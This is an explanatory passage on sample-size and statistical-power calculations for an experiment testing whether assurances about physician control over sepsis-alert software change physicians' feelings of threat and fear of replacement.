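To run the missing experiment with the sepsis software, researchers could have half of the physicians read that the doctor decides after seeing the alert, and the other half read that the software starts treatment itself. All of them would then rate how threatened they felt. The number of physicians needed depends on how large the effect is relative to the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary.

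In Ackerhans's data, the standard deviation of threat was 0.708 points on the 1-to-5 scale. Requiring a signature raised threat by 0.339 points when the alert came without an explanation, and 0.339 ÷ 0.708 is about 0.48 standard deviations. A standard approximation gives the size of each group:

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists.

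| Size of effect to detect | Standard deviations | Points on the 1-to-5 scale | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect Ackerhans planned for | 0.85 | 0.60 | 23 |
| A signature on a bare alert | 0.48 | 0.34 | About 70 |
| A signature, averaged over all versions | 0.245 | 0.17 | About 260 |
| A small effect | 0.20 | 0.14 | Nearly 400 |

Ackerhans planned for at least 23 people in each of the eight groups, enough to detect a difference between two versions only if it is very large. Most effects on threat are probably smaller. The effect on fear of replacement could be smaller still, because a promise about who makes each decision isn't a promise about jobs.

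A trial with 70 physicians in each group could easily miss a modest benefit. If it found no difference, the 95% confidence interval would still extend about 0.23 points in each direction, so the promise might have reassured people a little or made them slightly more anxious. The median study in Jackson's review had 86 participants. Split into two equal groups, a study of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

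Researchers could recruit far fewer physicians by asking each one to rate both versions. If the two ratings had a correlation of 0.5, the study would need about 200 physicians to detect the small effect, instead of nearly 800. Many studies of diagnosis use designs like this. But physicians who read one version after the other would see what the researchers were testing, and might give the answers they thought the researchers expected. This matters less when physicians are reading X-rays, because guessing the purpose of the study doesn't reveal the diagnosis.

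The average threat rating in Ackerhans's experiment was 1.9 on a scale that starts at 1, so a reassuring promise could not lower it much. Software that drafts the diagnosis and treatment plan would probably be more threatening, and so a better test of such a promise.

Testing whether the promise reassures students more than physicians would be much harder, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, that means more than 3,000 people. The basic experiment could be added to a survey as large as the American Medical Association's in 2026, which had 1,692 physicians, about twice as many as needed to detect a small effect. It would require only two randomly assigned descriptions of the same software and a few questions about jobs.
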